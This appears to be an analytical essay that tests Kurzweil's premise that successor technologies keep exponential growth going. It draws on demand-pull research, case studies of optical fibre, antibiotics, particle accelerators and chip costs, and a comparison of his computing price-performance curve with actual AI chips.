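Even a wide margin of error on a fitted S-curve can mislead, because it covers errors in the fit but not the possibility that a single S-curve is the wrong description. Modis fitted one S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it stays below 10 billion throughout this century. He fitted another to the period since the time of Christ, using points fifty years apart, and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, give or take 75%. The lower end of that range, about 440 billion, is still more than forty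 times the population that the first curve gives for 2100.

Modis suggests that both curves could be right, with the first as one step in a chain that leads towards the second. This keeps the larger ceiling but weakens the argument against Kurzweil, because if another S-curve can always follow the one that is levelling off, a visible bend does not show that long-run growth is over. Modis replies that such chains have slow periods between steps. In the arithmetic of the five technologies, however, growth need not slow between steps if each successor overtakes early enough.

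According to Modis, Kurzweil replies that exponential trends will turn into S-curves, but only after the Singularity, his name for a time around 2045 when he expects machine intelligence to far exceed human intelligence. On this view, the physical limits are too far away to affect the forecast.

Arguing from physical limits is better than fitting a ceiling to early data, because the limits don't depend on past growth. But many technologies stop well below their physical limits. Ordinary cars have not become steadily faster, though engineers could make them so. Modis predicts that computers will likewise fall at least 25 powers of ten short of Kurzweil's ultimate figure of 10⁵⁰ operations a second, mostly because people will no longer want more computing power.

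## Whether demand produces a successor technology

Kurzweil, unlike Modis, expects computing power to keep growing as long as people want more of it, because some technology will arrive to meet the demand. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he counted "at least twenty paradigms waiting to take over from Moore's Law". Nobody could be sure which would take over, but he held that one always does.

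A long list of candidates is reassuring only if they can fail separately. Suppose each of the twenty has a one-in-ten chance of working. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If there is also an even chance that a shared obstacle, such as the cost of a new kind of factory, stops all of them, the probability falls to 44%, and adding candidates cannot raise it above 50%. Kurzweil therefore needs a reason to think that demand will overcome the obstacles the candidates share.

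### Invention follows sales

The classic evidence for this premise comes from patents. *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (Schmookler, 1962) compared about a century of US railway patents with railway investment and share prices, and found that the three rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents usually changed direction one to three years after investment, so waves of invention are unlikely to have caused the waves of investment. About 250 important railway inventions, listed separately, did not lead investment either.

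Schmookler's explanation was that inventions earn more in a larger market. An improvement to a locomotive costs about as much to invent whether railways buy a hundred locomotives or ten thousand, but the income from it grows with every sale. If the work costs $1 million and the improvement earns $1,000 per locomotive, the inventor breaks even after a thousand sales, and so has more reason to finish the work when orders are high.

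Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, built this market-size effect into a model of economic growth. Researchers in the model choose between two kinds of machine, each of which works with a different input, such as skilled or unskilled labour. A plentiful input means more users for its machines, which raises the return to inventing them. But goods made with a scarce input fetch higher prices, and this price effect pulls research the other way. For a given state of technology, the relative reward for research on the input Z, compared with the input L, is proportional to

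(Z/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 2, making Z four times as plentiful doubles the relative reward for research on its machines. If σ is 0.5, the same change cuts the reward to a quarter. Market size therefore wins only when σ is above 1. The model also assumes that money spent on either kind of research does yield new machines, so it explains the direction of invention and takes its success for granted.

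Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, tested how closely invention follows demand, using patents from 443 large US companies. Schmookler had found that an industry's investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents for the equipment it used, but his sample had at most 23 industries and too many old ones, such as paper and clothing. Across Scherer's 245 industries, investment accounted for 54%. On a logarithmic fit, an industry with twice the investment had about 61% more inventions in the equipment it used. The link was much weaker for new materials, where an industry's purchases accounted for only about 15% of the variation.

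Sales and patents can also rise together because a scientific advance has raised both. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, addressed this problem by using changes in the age structure of the US population, which enlarge the market for some drugs and shrink it for others regardless of scientific advances. They found that market size had a large effect on the number of new drugs. In an earlier version, they estimated that a 1% larger potential market brings 4% to 6% more new drugs, though that count includes generic copies of existing ones. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* reports a response of well under half a percent, and estimates that each additional drug requires about $1.8 billion of extra revenue. Larger markets seem to bring more drugs, but estimates of how many more differ by roughly a factor of ten.

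### What the demand studies leave out

Most of Schmookler's evidence concerns improvements within established industries. He accepted that pioneer inventions must first create an industry. A successor paradigm is closer to a pioneer invention than to an improvement such as a better locomotive. Until about 1912, strong demand for rail transport raised railway sales, which drew inventors towards improving the existing technology. Cars and lorries then gave travellers a successor and took the railways' traffic, and railway patents went into a long decline as inventors moved to fields that paid more.

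*Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974) objects that Schmookler in effect treats inventions as available to every industry at the same price, even though some are much harder to make than others. For example, people presumably wanted to survive infections as much in 1750 as in 1950, but before about 1850 doctors could offer them little besides protection against smallpox.

The best-known attack came from Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. They examined eight studies often cited as proof that demand produces innovations, and judged many of their conclusions invalid. Their main objection was that the studies counted almost any need as demand, and human needs are unlimited. Economists use the word to mean how much people will buy at each price. One of the studies, as described in Chidamber and Kon's *A Research Retrospective of Innovation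 Inception and Success* (1993), traced 45% of successful innovations mainly to market factors and another 30% to manufacturing, and classed all of these as responses to demand.

Most of the studies also looked only at innovations that had succeeded. Firms seldom finish products that nobody wants, so researchers who start from finished products will find a need behind nearly all of them and miss the needs that no product met. Project SAPPHO, a British study from the 1970s, did include failures, but it paired each one with a success aimed at the same market. That design can show that successful firms understood their users better, but not whether stronger demand produces more innovation, because both members of a pair faced the same demand. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but denied that it is sufficient.

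### Optical fibre

What else does a successor need? The dispute suggests four conditions:

- Researchers know of a physical effect that could do the job, and its limits lie well beyond current practice.
- Buyers will pay enough to cover the cost of developing and making the successor.
- Some niche will buy it while it is still immature.
- Nothing else already performs the function well enough.

Optical fibre eventually met all four, though the physical one looked hopeless at first. In the early 1960s, the clearest glass in the reference books lost about one decibel of light per metre, which would leave only a tenth of the light after ten metres. According to Hecht's *The Remarkable Fiber Optic Vision Of Charles Kao*, Rudolf Kompfner, a research manager at Bell Laboratories, told a colleague to forget the idea.

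Charles Kao, an engineer at a British telecommunications laboratory, asked how clear glass could become if manufacturers purified it. Telephone links needed a loss of no more than 20 decibels per kilometre, which leaves 1% of the light after one kilometre. In 1966 Kao and George Hockham reported that the only fundamental limit was scattering within the glass, at a few decibels per kilometre, according to Physics Today's *2009 Nobel Prize in Physics honors developments in information technology*. The rest of the loss came mainly from impurities. The American glass maker Corning reduced the loss to 17 decibels per kilometre in 1970 and about 2 in 1972, according to Laser Focus World's *Photonic Frontiers Fiber Optics*. A Japanese team reached 0.2 in 1978 by using a longer wavelength, at which glass scatters less light.

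There was also money to develop fibre. Telephone companies charged premium prices for long-distance calls, and US regulators guaranteed AT&T a profit while requiring it to spend part of its income on research. Fibre was commercially useful before it could cross an ocean, because telephone companies could use it between local exchanges about ten kilometres apart. Military agencies also supported it because it was light and immune to electromagnetic interference. Satellites could carry calls between continents, but Hecht notes in his history of the industry that regulators had barred AT&T from operating them since the mid-1960s.

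Demand even prompted the decisive work. According to Hecht's *The Breakthrough Birth of Low-Loss Fiber Optics*, the British Post Office wanted to send telephone signals through glass, and a visitor from Corning took the idea back to his company. But the same demand for capacity had kept Bell working on hollow pipes through the 1960s. Bell expected some of that demand to come from the Picturephone, a video telephone that needed as much capacity as 96 ordinary calls, but hardly anyone bought it. Fibre also depended on advances made outside telephony. Glass specialists at the University of Sheffield, where a doctoral student was studying how iron impurities absorb light, told Kao that purer glass could meet the target. In 1970, a few months before Corning announced its fibre, physicists in Leningrad demonstrated a diode laser that ran continuously at room temperature, the kind of compact light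 source that fibre needed.

### Antibiotics

Successors to existing antibiotics arrived much more slowly, despite a strong need. Resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019. The hardest to treat are often Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli*, whose extra outer membrane keeps many drugs out. Chemists discovered the quinolones in 1962, and no other new class effective against Gram-negative bacteria reached patients for roughly half a century.

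For part of that time the market was large and companies were trying. Between 1995 and 2001, GlaxoSmithKline and a predecessor company ran 70 large screens for new antibacterial compounds, most of them looking for a chemical that would block a particular bacterial protein. Only five screens produced compounds worth developing further. The company's researchers reported in 2007 that this success rate was four to five times lower than in other areas of medicine. Many compounds that blocked their target protein in a test tube could not get into a living bacterium or did not stay there. The screens had found plenty of targets but no general way to get compounds past the membrane, so the physical condition was not met.

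Commercial conditions also worked against new antibiotics. Older, cheap drugs still cure most infections, a course of treatment lasts days, and doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to slow the spread of resistance. As a result, a new drug sells very little even where it is most needed. The American company Achaogen developed plazomicin, a new member of an old class of antibiotics, to treat resistant infections. US regulators approved it in 2018, but it brought in less than $1 million that year, and Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. The research had produced a working drug, but the medical need for it did not generate enough sales to pay for research.

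In March 2025 US regulators approved gepotidacin, GlaxoSmithKline's first-in-class pill for urinary infections, which *E. coli* usually causes. Public money had paid for part of its development. A defender of Kurzweil's premise can fairly cite the drug as a successor that eventually arrived, but it is little help to anyone who had extrapolated from the antibiotics of the 1940s and 1950s and expected the next class on schedule.

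### The price of entry

Schmookler reasoned that a large market pays for invention because the cost of inventing stays fixed while sales grow. Chip making is a test of this reasoning because its fixed costs have grown too. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. The actual rise has been slower. A leading factory cost somewhat over $1 billion in the mid-1990s. In 2023 the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated a cost of about $28 billion for a factory making 50,000 wafers a month with the 2-nanometre process, which entered mass production in 2025. That is roughly a twentyfold rise in thirty years, or a doubling about every seven. In March 2025 the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC said it planned to spend $165 billion on six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona.

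Demand has also grown, but more slowly than the cost of a factory. Worldwide chip sales rose from about $144 billion in 1995 to nearly $800 billion in 2025, while the cost of one leading factory rose from under 1% of a year's sales to about 3.5%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the burden, because a modern factory processes more and larger wafers. Still, the number of companies making the most advanced processors has fallen from about two dozen in the early 2000s to three (TSMC, Samsung and Intel), and the state-backed Japanese firm Rapidus is trying to join them.

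The more expensive each new generation of silicon becomes, the more a cheaper alternative would earn. But while its own products are still immature, the alternative has to compete with an industry that has already paid for its factories and learned to run them. All candidates that need new factories face this obstacle, so their chances of success are not independent. A candidate that can be made on existing production lines avoids much of this difficulty. So does one that a government funds, as governments fund particle accelerators, but its progress then depends on government budgets as well as on customers.

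### Probability, date and slope

Demand makes a successor more likely because it funds more attempts and sustains them after failures, but it is a much weaker guide to when one will arrive. Schmookler himself wrote of "a chronic tendency of technology to lag behind demand", and a lag of unknown length is enough to make a forecast of the envelope unreliable. Doubling the wait between equal steps halves the envelope's growth rate, even when demand is strong.

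Experts close to the work also don't reliably know how long the lag will be. Laser Focus World's *Fiberoptics* recalls that Kompfner did not expect the new diode lasers to serve in practical communications until "probably well into the 1980s". The first commercial fibres, however, went into service in 1977.

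## Particle accelerators and the Livingston plot

Particle accelerators supplied one of the longest-running exponential envelopes in technology, though growth has since slowed. An accelerator uses electric fields to drive charged particles, such as protons and electrons, to high speed so that physicists can smash them into other particles and study what comes out. The usual unit of energy is the electronvolt (eV), the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt. An MeV is a million eV, a GeV is a billion and a TeV is a trillion.

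M. Stanley Livingston, who helped build the first cyclotron as a student, charted the energies of accelerators in a 1954 book. According to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*, he noted that new machines raised the record energy tenfold every six years, a doubling time of less than two years. Later physicists kept the chart up to date. Tigner (1981), in *Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program*, put the gain over the previous fifty years at ten-million-fold, or tenfold about every seven years.

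### From high voltage to colliding beams

In Tigner's version of the chart, each type of accelerator improves quickly and then levels off, and a new type takes over. This is the pattern in Kurzweil's first two premises, and the physical reasons for it are well understood.

Electrostatic generators, such as the one John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton used to split atomic nuclei in 1932, push a particle once through a very high voltage. Sparks limit the voltage they can reach. The cyclotron, which first ran in 1931, avoids this problem by using a magnet to bend particles into a spiral, so that the same modest voltage accelerates them on every turn.

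A cyclotron's electric field alternates at a fixed frequency, so every turn has to take the same time. Close to the speed of light, particles gain energy while barely speeding up, and they fall out of step with the field. The synchrocyclotron of the 1940s corrected the timing by varying the frequency, but it still needed a magnet large enough to cover the particles' whole spiral path. The cost of a conventional cyclotron rose with the cube of its energy.

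A synchrotron strengthens its magnetic field as the particles gain energy, which keeps them on one circle, so that a narrow ring of magnets is enough. In the 1950s, physicists learned to squeeze the beam with a series of magnets (strong focusing), which made much larger rings affordable. The energy of a ring then depends on only two things:

E (in GeV) = 0.3 × B × ρ

B is the magnetic field in tesla and ρ is the bending radius in metres. Magnets with iron cores and ordinary copper coils are limited to about 2 tesla. The superconducting magnets of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN reach 8.3 tesla. With a bending radius of 2,800 metres, that gives about 7,000 GeV, or 7 TeV.

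Until the 1960s, accelerators fired their beams at stationary targets. Most of the energy in such a collision goes into carrying the debris forwards, leaving little to make new particles. A collider fires two beams at each other, so nearly all the energy is available to make them.

### The change of unit

Colliders posed a problem for the chart because the new technology would not have set a record for beam energy. CERN's Intersecting Storage Rings, which began colliding protons in 1971, had beams of only 31 GeV, while Fermilab, near Chicago, was sending 500 GeV protons at stationary targets a few years later.

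Physicists therefore plot a collider at the beam energy that a stationary-target machine would need to match its collisions. Let s be the square of the collision energy. For a beam of energy E striking a proton at rest, s is very nearly 2Em, where m is the proton's mass expressed as an energy, 0.938 GeV. Hence

E = s/(2m)

The LHC collides two 6.8 TeV beams, giving a collision energy of 13.6 TeV, or 1.36 × 10¹³ eV. Squaring this and dividing by 2 × 0.938 × 10⁹ eV gives 9.9 × 10¹⁶ eV, or almost 100,000 TeV. The LHC therefore appears on the chart at more than 14,000 times the energy of its beams.

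Without this conversion, the line would have bent much earlier, since actual beam energy has risen only about fourteenfold since Fermilab's 500 GeV. The conversion is justified because physicists are interested in the energy of the collision. They could also plot collision energy directly. Since E is proportional to the square of collision energy, the line would be just as straight, with half the slope.

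King, in *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*, written around 2000, fitted such a line. Collision energy had risen tenfold every 13 years, and the formula for proton colliders gives the year in which a given energy was due:

year = 1984 + 13 × log₁₀(collision energy in TeV)

The table applies it to the main proton colliders, two of which used antiprotons for the second beam. The energies and starting dates of the completed machines come from *Ultimate Colliders* (Shiltsev, 2023), and each energy is the highest the machine reached.

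| Collider | Start | Collision energy (TeV) | Equivalent beam energy (TeV) | Year due on King's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersecting Storage Rings | 1971 | 0.063 | 2.1 | 1968 |
| Super Proton–Antiproton Synchrotron | 1981 | 0.91 | 440 | 1983 |
| Tevatron | 1987 | 1.96 | 2,050 | 1988 |
| Large Hadron Collider | 2009 | 13.6 | 98,600 | 1999 |
| Superconducting Super Collider | cancelled 1993 | 40 | 853,000 | 2005 |
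| Future Circular Collider (protons) | mid-2070s, if approved | 85 | 3.9 million | 2009 |

The first three machines are close to the line, but the line was drawn from data that included them. The LHC was the first out-of-sample test, and it arrived ten years later than the line predicted.

### The bend

From the Intersecting Storage Rings to Fermilab's Tevatron, collision energy grew tenfold about every eleven years. The next sevenfold increase took until 2022, a pace of tenfold in roughly forty years. On King's line, a proton collider starting in 2026 would reach 1,700 TeV, 125 times the LHC's energy.

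The Superconducting Super Collider would have postponed the bend. The United States had begun building this 40 TeV machine in Texas, in a ring more than 80 kilometres around, when Congress cancelled it in 1993. King notes that it would have been above the line if it had been running by about 2000. Fourteen months after the cancellation, CERN's member states approved the less ambitious LHC, which went into an existing tunnel. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, argues that the two projects faced the same pressures and differed only in the willingness to see them through. CERN reduced its permanent staff by about 800 to pay for the LHC.

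King also sketched how colliders could keep to the historical pace. Under this plan, a 200–400 TeV proton collider would start between 2014 and 2018, and a collider of muons, heavier relatives of the electron, would reach 1,000 TeV in 2041. King meant to show that the plan was plausible, not to predict what would happen. None of the machines due by now exists.

The LHC stopped in late June 2026 for a multi-year upgrade, mainly to produce more collisions, and should then run until 2041. In May 2026 CERN (2026) announced its preferred successor to the LHC, FCC-ee, which would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. A decision is due by 2028. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) describes a 90.7-kilometre ring running at four energies, all far below the LHC's, so it would not extend the energy record. It would make precise measurements of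 known particles such as the Higgs boson, discovered at the LHC in 2012. It would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs and start in the late 2040s. In October 2026 WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that CERN faced difficult negotiations over the funding.

The 85 TeV proton collider would follow FCC-ee in the same tunnel. *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025) gives the mid-2070s as the earliest start on that plan, some 65 years behind King's line. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025) puts the construction cost at 18.9 billion francs, more than half of it for magnets. Skipping FCC-ee could bring the start forward to about 2055, but the cost would then include the tunnel and rise to 28.4 billion francs. A muon collider could explore similar territory at lower energy, because a muon brings all its energy to a collision while a proton's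 is divided among its constituents. Arduini and colleagues judge that it isn't yet mature enough to be confident it would work.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) looked for sudden jumps in this record and found none equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. This held for particle energy, collision energy and the Lorentz factor, which expresses how strongly relativity affects a moving particle. Even the move to colliders therefore roughly followed the existing trend, once the units were converted. Because the test was designed to detect progress that arrived early, it provides little evidence about a slowdown.

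### A successor that has waited since 1979

Accelerator builders in 1980 had a candidate for the next technology, which was to accelerate particles in a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their atoms. Bernard's *Laser Wakefield Acceleration of Particle in a Plasma* traces the idea to a 1979 paper by Toshiki Tajima and John Dawson. A laser pulse or a dense bunch of particles passes through the plasma and pushes the electrons aside. As the electrons swing back, they form a wave with a strong electric field. Another bunch of particles, following at the right distance, gains energy from the wave.

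Chigusa, Knapen and colleagues (2026), in *Searches for electroweak singlets at future plasma wakefield colliders*, compare electric fields of several billion volts per metre in plasma with about 100 million in the metal cavities of conventional accelerators. In 2007 physicists in California doubled the energy of some of the electrons in a 42 GeV beam in under a metre of plasma, a gain that would take about 420 metres of such cavities. *Particle-In-Cell Modeling of Plasma-Based Accelerators in Two and Three Dimensions* (2015) compares earlier plasma experiments with the Livingston plot and finds that their energies rose faster than those of conventional machines.

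But a collider has to bring many particles to high energy and keep them in an extremely narrow beam. One plasma stage adds only several GeV, so the beam has to pass through many stages. If each adds 5 GeV, a 5 TeV beam needs a thousand. Losing 0.1% of the particles at each stage would leave 37% of them at the end, and losing 1% would leave about one in 23,000. *Report on the Advanced Linear Collider Study Group (ALEGRO) Workshop 2026* (Verra, Cros and Muggli, 2026) lists coupling just two multi-GeV stages without loss of beam quality as an important demonstration still to be made.

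Plasma accelerators also have difficulty with positrons, because the positive ions left behind when the plasma's electrons move aside pull an electron beam together but push a positron beam apart. According to Chigusa and colleagues, the best schemes for positrons would yield about a tenth as many collisions for a given beam power as conventional technology. Colliding electrons with electrons, or converting the electron beams into gamma rays before they collide, would avoid the need for positrons. The gamma-ray option looks promising for some searches.

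A flat beam works better than a round one of the same area because the collision rate depends on the product of the beam's width and height, while the energy that particles radiate as the beams meet depends on their sum. But plasma tends to mix the particles' horizontal and vertical motion, which makes a flat beam rounder.

Gaps between stages also cancel much of the advantage in length. Verra and colleagues expect an average of more than 500 million volts per metre over the whole machine, so a 10 TeV collider could still be up to 20 kilometres long. They expect it to come after the next precision collider, and their study group has no dedicated funding. Plasma accelerators have found a niche in driving experimental X-ray and other light sources, which have less strict beam requirements. Kurzweil expects successors to develop in niches like this, but plasma accelerators have been in development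 for over forty years and are not ready to replace conventional accelerators.

### Physics, demand or money

Proton colliders have reached 13.6 TeV, far below the estimated physical limit. Particles on a curved path radiate energy, and for a given particle the loss per turn rises with the fourth power of its energy. Shiltsev estimates that this limits circular electron colliders to about 1 TeV and proton ones to around 25,000 TeV. Higher energies cost more, though, because they need stronger magnets or a larger ring, and a higher collision rate. Many of the reactions of interest become rarer with the square of the collision energy, so a machine with ten times the energy needs a hundred times the collision rate to produce as many of them.

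Weaker demand is a more plausible explanation. Panofsky (1983), in *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?*, observed that theory predicted few definite energies at which new particles should appear, so the case for the next step had to rest on general arguments. The LHC has found no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson in 2012 that would indicate such an energy, and CERN's preference for a precision machine is consistent with weaker demand. But physicists still want collisions at energies well beyond the LHC's reach, and the 85 TeV collider remains in CERN's long-term plans. Because they lack a funder at the present price, this is a need rather than demand, a distinction Mowery and Rosenberg insisted on.

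Rising costs best explain the timing, and physicists foresaw the problem. Tigner estimated that the cost per unit of beam energy had fallen a million-fold over fifty years while energy rose ten-million-fold, implying that the price of a leading machine rose about tenfold. Even if unit costs kept falling at the old rate, each new machine would take a larger share of the field's resources. Panofsky added that no known technology promised a lower cost per unit of energy as machines grew. He wrote that after a few more large proton colliders, either new technology would take over or the drive to higher energies "will have to come to an end".

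Panofsky also compared two cost estimates for a collider with 20 TeV beams. Enthusiasts thought they could build one in the desert for $750 million, or about $40 per MeV of beam energy. Experience at Fermilab suggested about $500 per MeV, or $10 billion in total, and Panofsky doubted that anyone could afford a great leap at that price. The Super Collider was designed for 20 TeV beams. When Congress cancelled it, its estimated cost was about $11 billion, or roughly $7.5 billion in 1983 prices, much closer to the estimate based on Fermilab's experience.

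This also limits how much Canelli's point about willpower can explain. A completed Super Collider would have kept the record near the line until about 2005, but just four years later the line was at 85 TeV. At the planned proton collider's cost per TeV, reaching the line's 2026 value of 1,700 TeV would cost nearly 380 billion francs, while Shiltsev puts the world's annual budget for high-energy physics at about $4 billion. More determined governments could have delayed the bend by some years, but only a much cheaper way to accelerate particles could have prevented it.

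Tigner's paper contains a chart of costs and an extrapolation of the energy chart that reaches 20 TeV beams by about 2000. The cost chart gave the better forecast. The energy chart showed no sign of the coming slowdown, and the LHC's beams are still at 6.8 TeV.

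## Computing after 2010: predicted successors and actual price-performance

Computing has not slowed as sharply as particle accelerators have, and Kurzweil made his most exact forecasts about it. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He expected three-dimensional circuits, which he called the sixth paradigm, to then replace flat chips. His leading example was the carbon nanotube, a tube of carbon atoms about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. By his estimate, one cubic inch of circuits made from nanotubes would have a million times the computing power of a human brain. He also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing as further possibilities.

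### The candidates in 2026

Moore's law slowed but did not end in 2019. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fitted 15.3 billion transistors on its largest chip of 2016 and 104 billion on each of the two pieces of silicon in its main AI chip of 2024. The count per piece doubled about every 2.9 years, and part of the increase came from using larger pieces. Transistors are not yet a few atoms wide, although some layers inside them are only a few atoms thick. "2-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing process, and the transistors and wires on such chips repeat at intervals of roughly 20 to 50 nanometres.

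Three-dimensional circuits are now in use, mainly for storing data. Flash memory now has more than 300 layers, and AI chips use stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Since 2022 the chip maker AMD has sold processors with an extra layer of memory bonded to them. Chip makers are still developing ways to stack the transistors that do the calculating, which is harder partly because heat has to escape from the inner layers.

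Carbon nanotube transistors work in the laboratory, but no company sells a processor made from them. Researchers at Stanford University built a simple computer from 178 nanotube transistors in 2013, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 in 2019. That is about half as many transistors as Intel put on a silicon processor in 1978.

The other candidates, optical, DNA and quantum computing, are no closer to taking over. Light carries data between computers, but optical processors are only at the pilot stage. The German company Q.ANT delivered one to a supercomputing centre in 2025. DNA computing is extremely slow. In 2011 a circuit of 130 DNA strands took hours to find the square root of a four-bit number. Quantum computers could eventually solve certain problems, such as simulating molecules, far faster than ordinary machines, but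 they are poorly suited to ordinary arithmetic. Google took a necessary step towards a useful quantum computer in December 2024, when it showed that its error correction improved as it used more qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits). None of these technologies has set a record for calculations per dollar.

### What carried performance instead

Kurzweil's essay assumed that smaller transistors would also be faster, so each generation of chips would have more transistors and run at a higher speed. This was true until the mid-2000s, because smaller transistors ran at lower voltages and gave off less heat. Then voltages could not fall much further, and clock speeds stalled at a few billion cycles a second. Designers had to use the extra transistors to do more calculations at once.

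The graphics processing unit (GPU) was already built that way. It has thousands of simple circuits that carry out the same instruction on different data, which suits both drawing images and running neural networks, whose main work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). In his 2001 talk, Kurzweil predicted that computers would be massively parallel within fifteen or twenty years, which is true of the chips that dominate AI. He expected engineers to achieve this largely by learning how the brain works, but GPUs were developed for video games.

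In 2017 Nvidia began adding circuits to its GPUs that only do matrix arithmetic. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices in a single clock cycle, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The product has 16 entries and each needs four multiplications, so the circuit did 64 multiplications per cycle, each followed by an addition, compared with one for an ordinary GPU core. Together with hardware for 16-bit numbers, introduced in 2016, these circuits raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

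Lower precision was another source of speed. Circuits for shorter numbers take up less space on the chip, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Neural networks tolerate the extra rounding, so AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and sometimes 4 bits. This source will soon run out, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and two more halvings would reduce it to a single bit.

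Faster arithmetic is of little use if data arrive too slowly. Stacked memory, which Nvidia adopted for these chips in 2016, more than doubled memory bandwidth in one step, from 333 to 732 billion bytes a second. All these improvements came from silicon production lines, so they didn't require a completely new kind of factory, whose cost is an obstacle for nanotubes.

The gains were very uneven. Across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, but data delivery rate per dollar by only 7.8%. Speed on the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations need has fallen in Nvidia's top chips since 2022, because the company gave the chip space to AI. A forecaster would therefore get a steep exponential from plotting these products' 16-bit arithmetic, but an envelope that has recently gone flat from plotting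 their 64-bit arithmetic.

### A sixth paradigm or the fifth continued

Kurzweil's example of a paradigm is shrinking the transistors on an integrated circuit, so GPUs continue the fifth paradigm. They also belong to it under Sood and Tellis's single-principle rule. Kurzweil's list of computing technologies still ends with integrated circuits in a talk from the 2020s, reproduced on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*.

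A new computing paradigm arguably did arrive about when Kurzweil expected one. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a defence of his curve, treats GPUs as a paradigm with an S-curve of their own. They replaced general-purpose processors for the fastest-growing kind of computing at about that time. Kurzweil also listed three-dimensional silicon as a successor, so stacked memory could count as its first stage.

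Each way of classifying GPUs creates a problem for a different part of Kurzweil's argument. If they continued the fifth paradigm, he was wrong about when it would run out, and exponential growth went on without a new paradigm taking over. If they were the sixth paradigm, the takeover came roughly on time but did not bring the faster growth that his theory predicts. A defender who doesn't commit to either classification can call GPUs new to show that successors arrive, and old to explain why growth has not sped up. With a definition that loose, almost any improvement in chip design could count as a successor, and the claim that one always arrives could never be proved wrong. Price-performance is a better test because it does not depend on whether GPUs are classified as a new paradigm.

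### The curve's score

The double exponential that Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023 and 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for 2026. The table compares this curve with five chips at their peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. The figure for the TPU v5e, a Google-designed AI chip, comes from Kurzweil's 2024 TED talk, as transcribed by The Singju Post, in which he put Google's machine at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* gives the figure for the RX 7600, an ordinary graphics card.

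The other three rows are based on data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so that using fewer bits per operation does not by itself count as progress. Dividing these figures by eight converts them to equivalent 8-bit operations.

| Chip | Type of calculation | Dollars of | Per second per $1,000 | Curve for that year | Shortfall |
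|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600 (2023) | 32-bit | 2023 | 7.9 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 140-fold |
| Nvidia H100 (2023 price) | 8-bit equivalent | 2025 | 6.3 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 170-fold |
| Google TPU v5e (2023) | probably 8-bit | 2023 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 80-fold |
| Google TPU v6e (2024) | 8-bit equivalent | 2025 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 50-fold |
| Nvidia GB300 (2025) | 8-bit equivalent | 2025 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | 280-fold |

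Google's chips look better partly because of how analysts price them. Google kept these chips for its own data centres and cloud customers, so Epoch prices the v6e at what Google paid its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit. The v5e price is also an estimate.

*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) identifies the v5e as the last entry in the data behind Kurzweil's 2024 book, and likewise finds those data two orders of magnitude below the forecast for 2023. Inflation explains little of the gap. Even if the curve uses dollars from about 2000, which bought 77% more than 2023 dollars, the v5e falls short by a factor of almost 50. The gap looks smaller when measured in time, since the curve reached the v5e's level at the start of 2017, about six years before the chip did.

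The type of calculation matters more than the dollars. From 2000 onwards the curve is measured in simple neural-network operations, the kind of work the 8-bit chips do, so the comparison is fair for them. For conventional 32-bit arithmetic, a defender could divide the curve by Kurzweil's factor of 100, which gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴ for 2023, and the RX 7600 comes close to that.

But the same division would cut the curve's value for 2001 from 4.5 billion to 45 million, which is far too low. Kurzweil wrote that year that the computing speed $1,000 could buy was rising by a million instructions per second every day, which implies a level of about 500 million if performance was doubling every year. Dividing the curve by nine is enough to match that level, but the RX 7600 still falls short of the lowered curve by a factor of about 15.

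Most of the error built up after the forecast. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. The forecast curve rises about 220,000-fold over the same period. Slower growth thus accounts for a factor of 20 in the v5e's 80-fold shortfall, and the remaining factor of four was already there in 2005.

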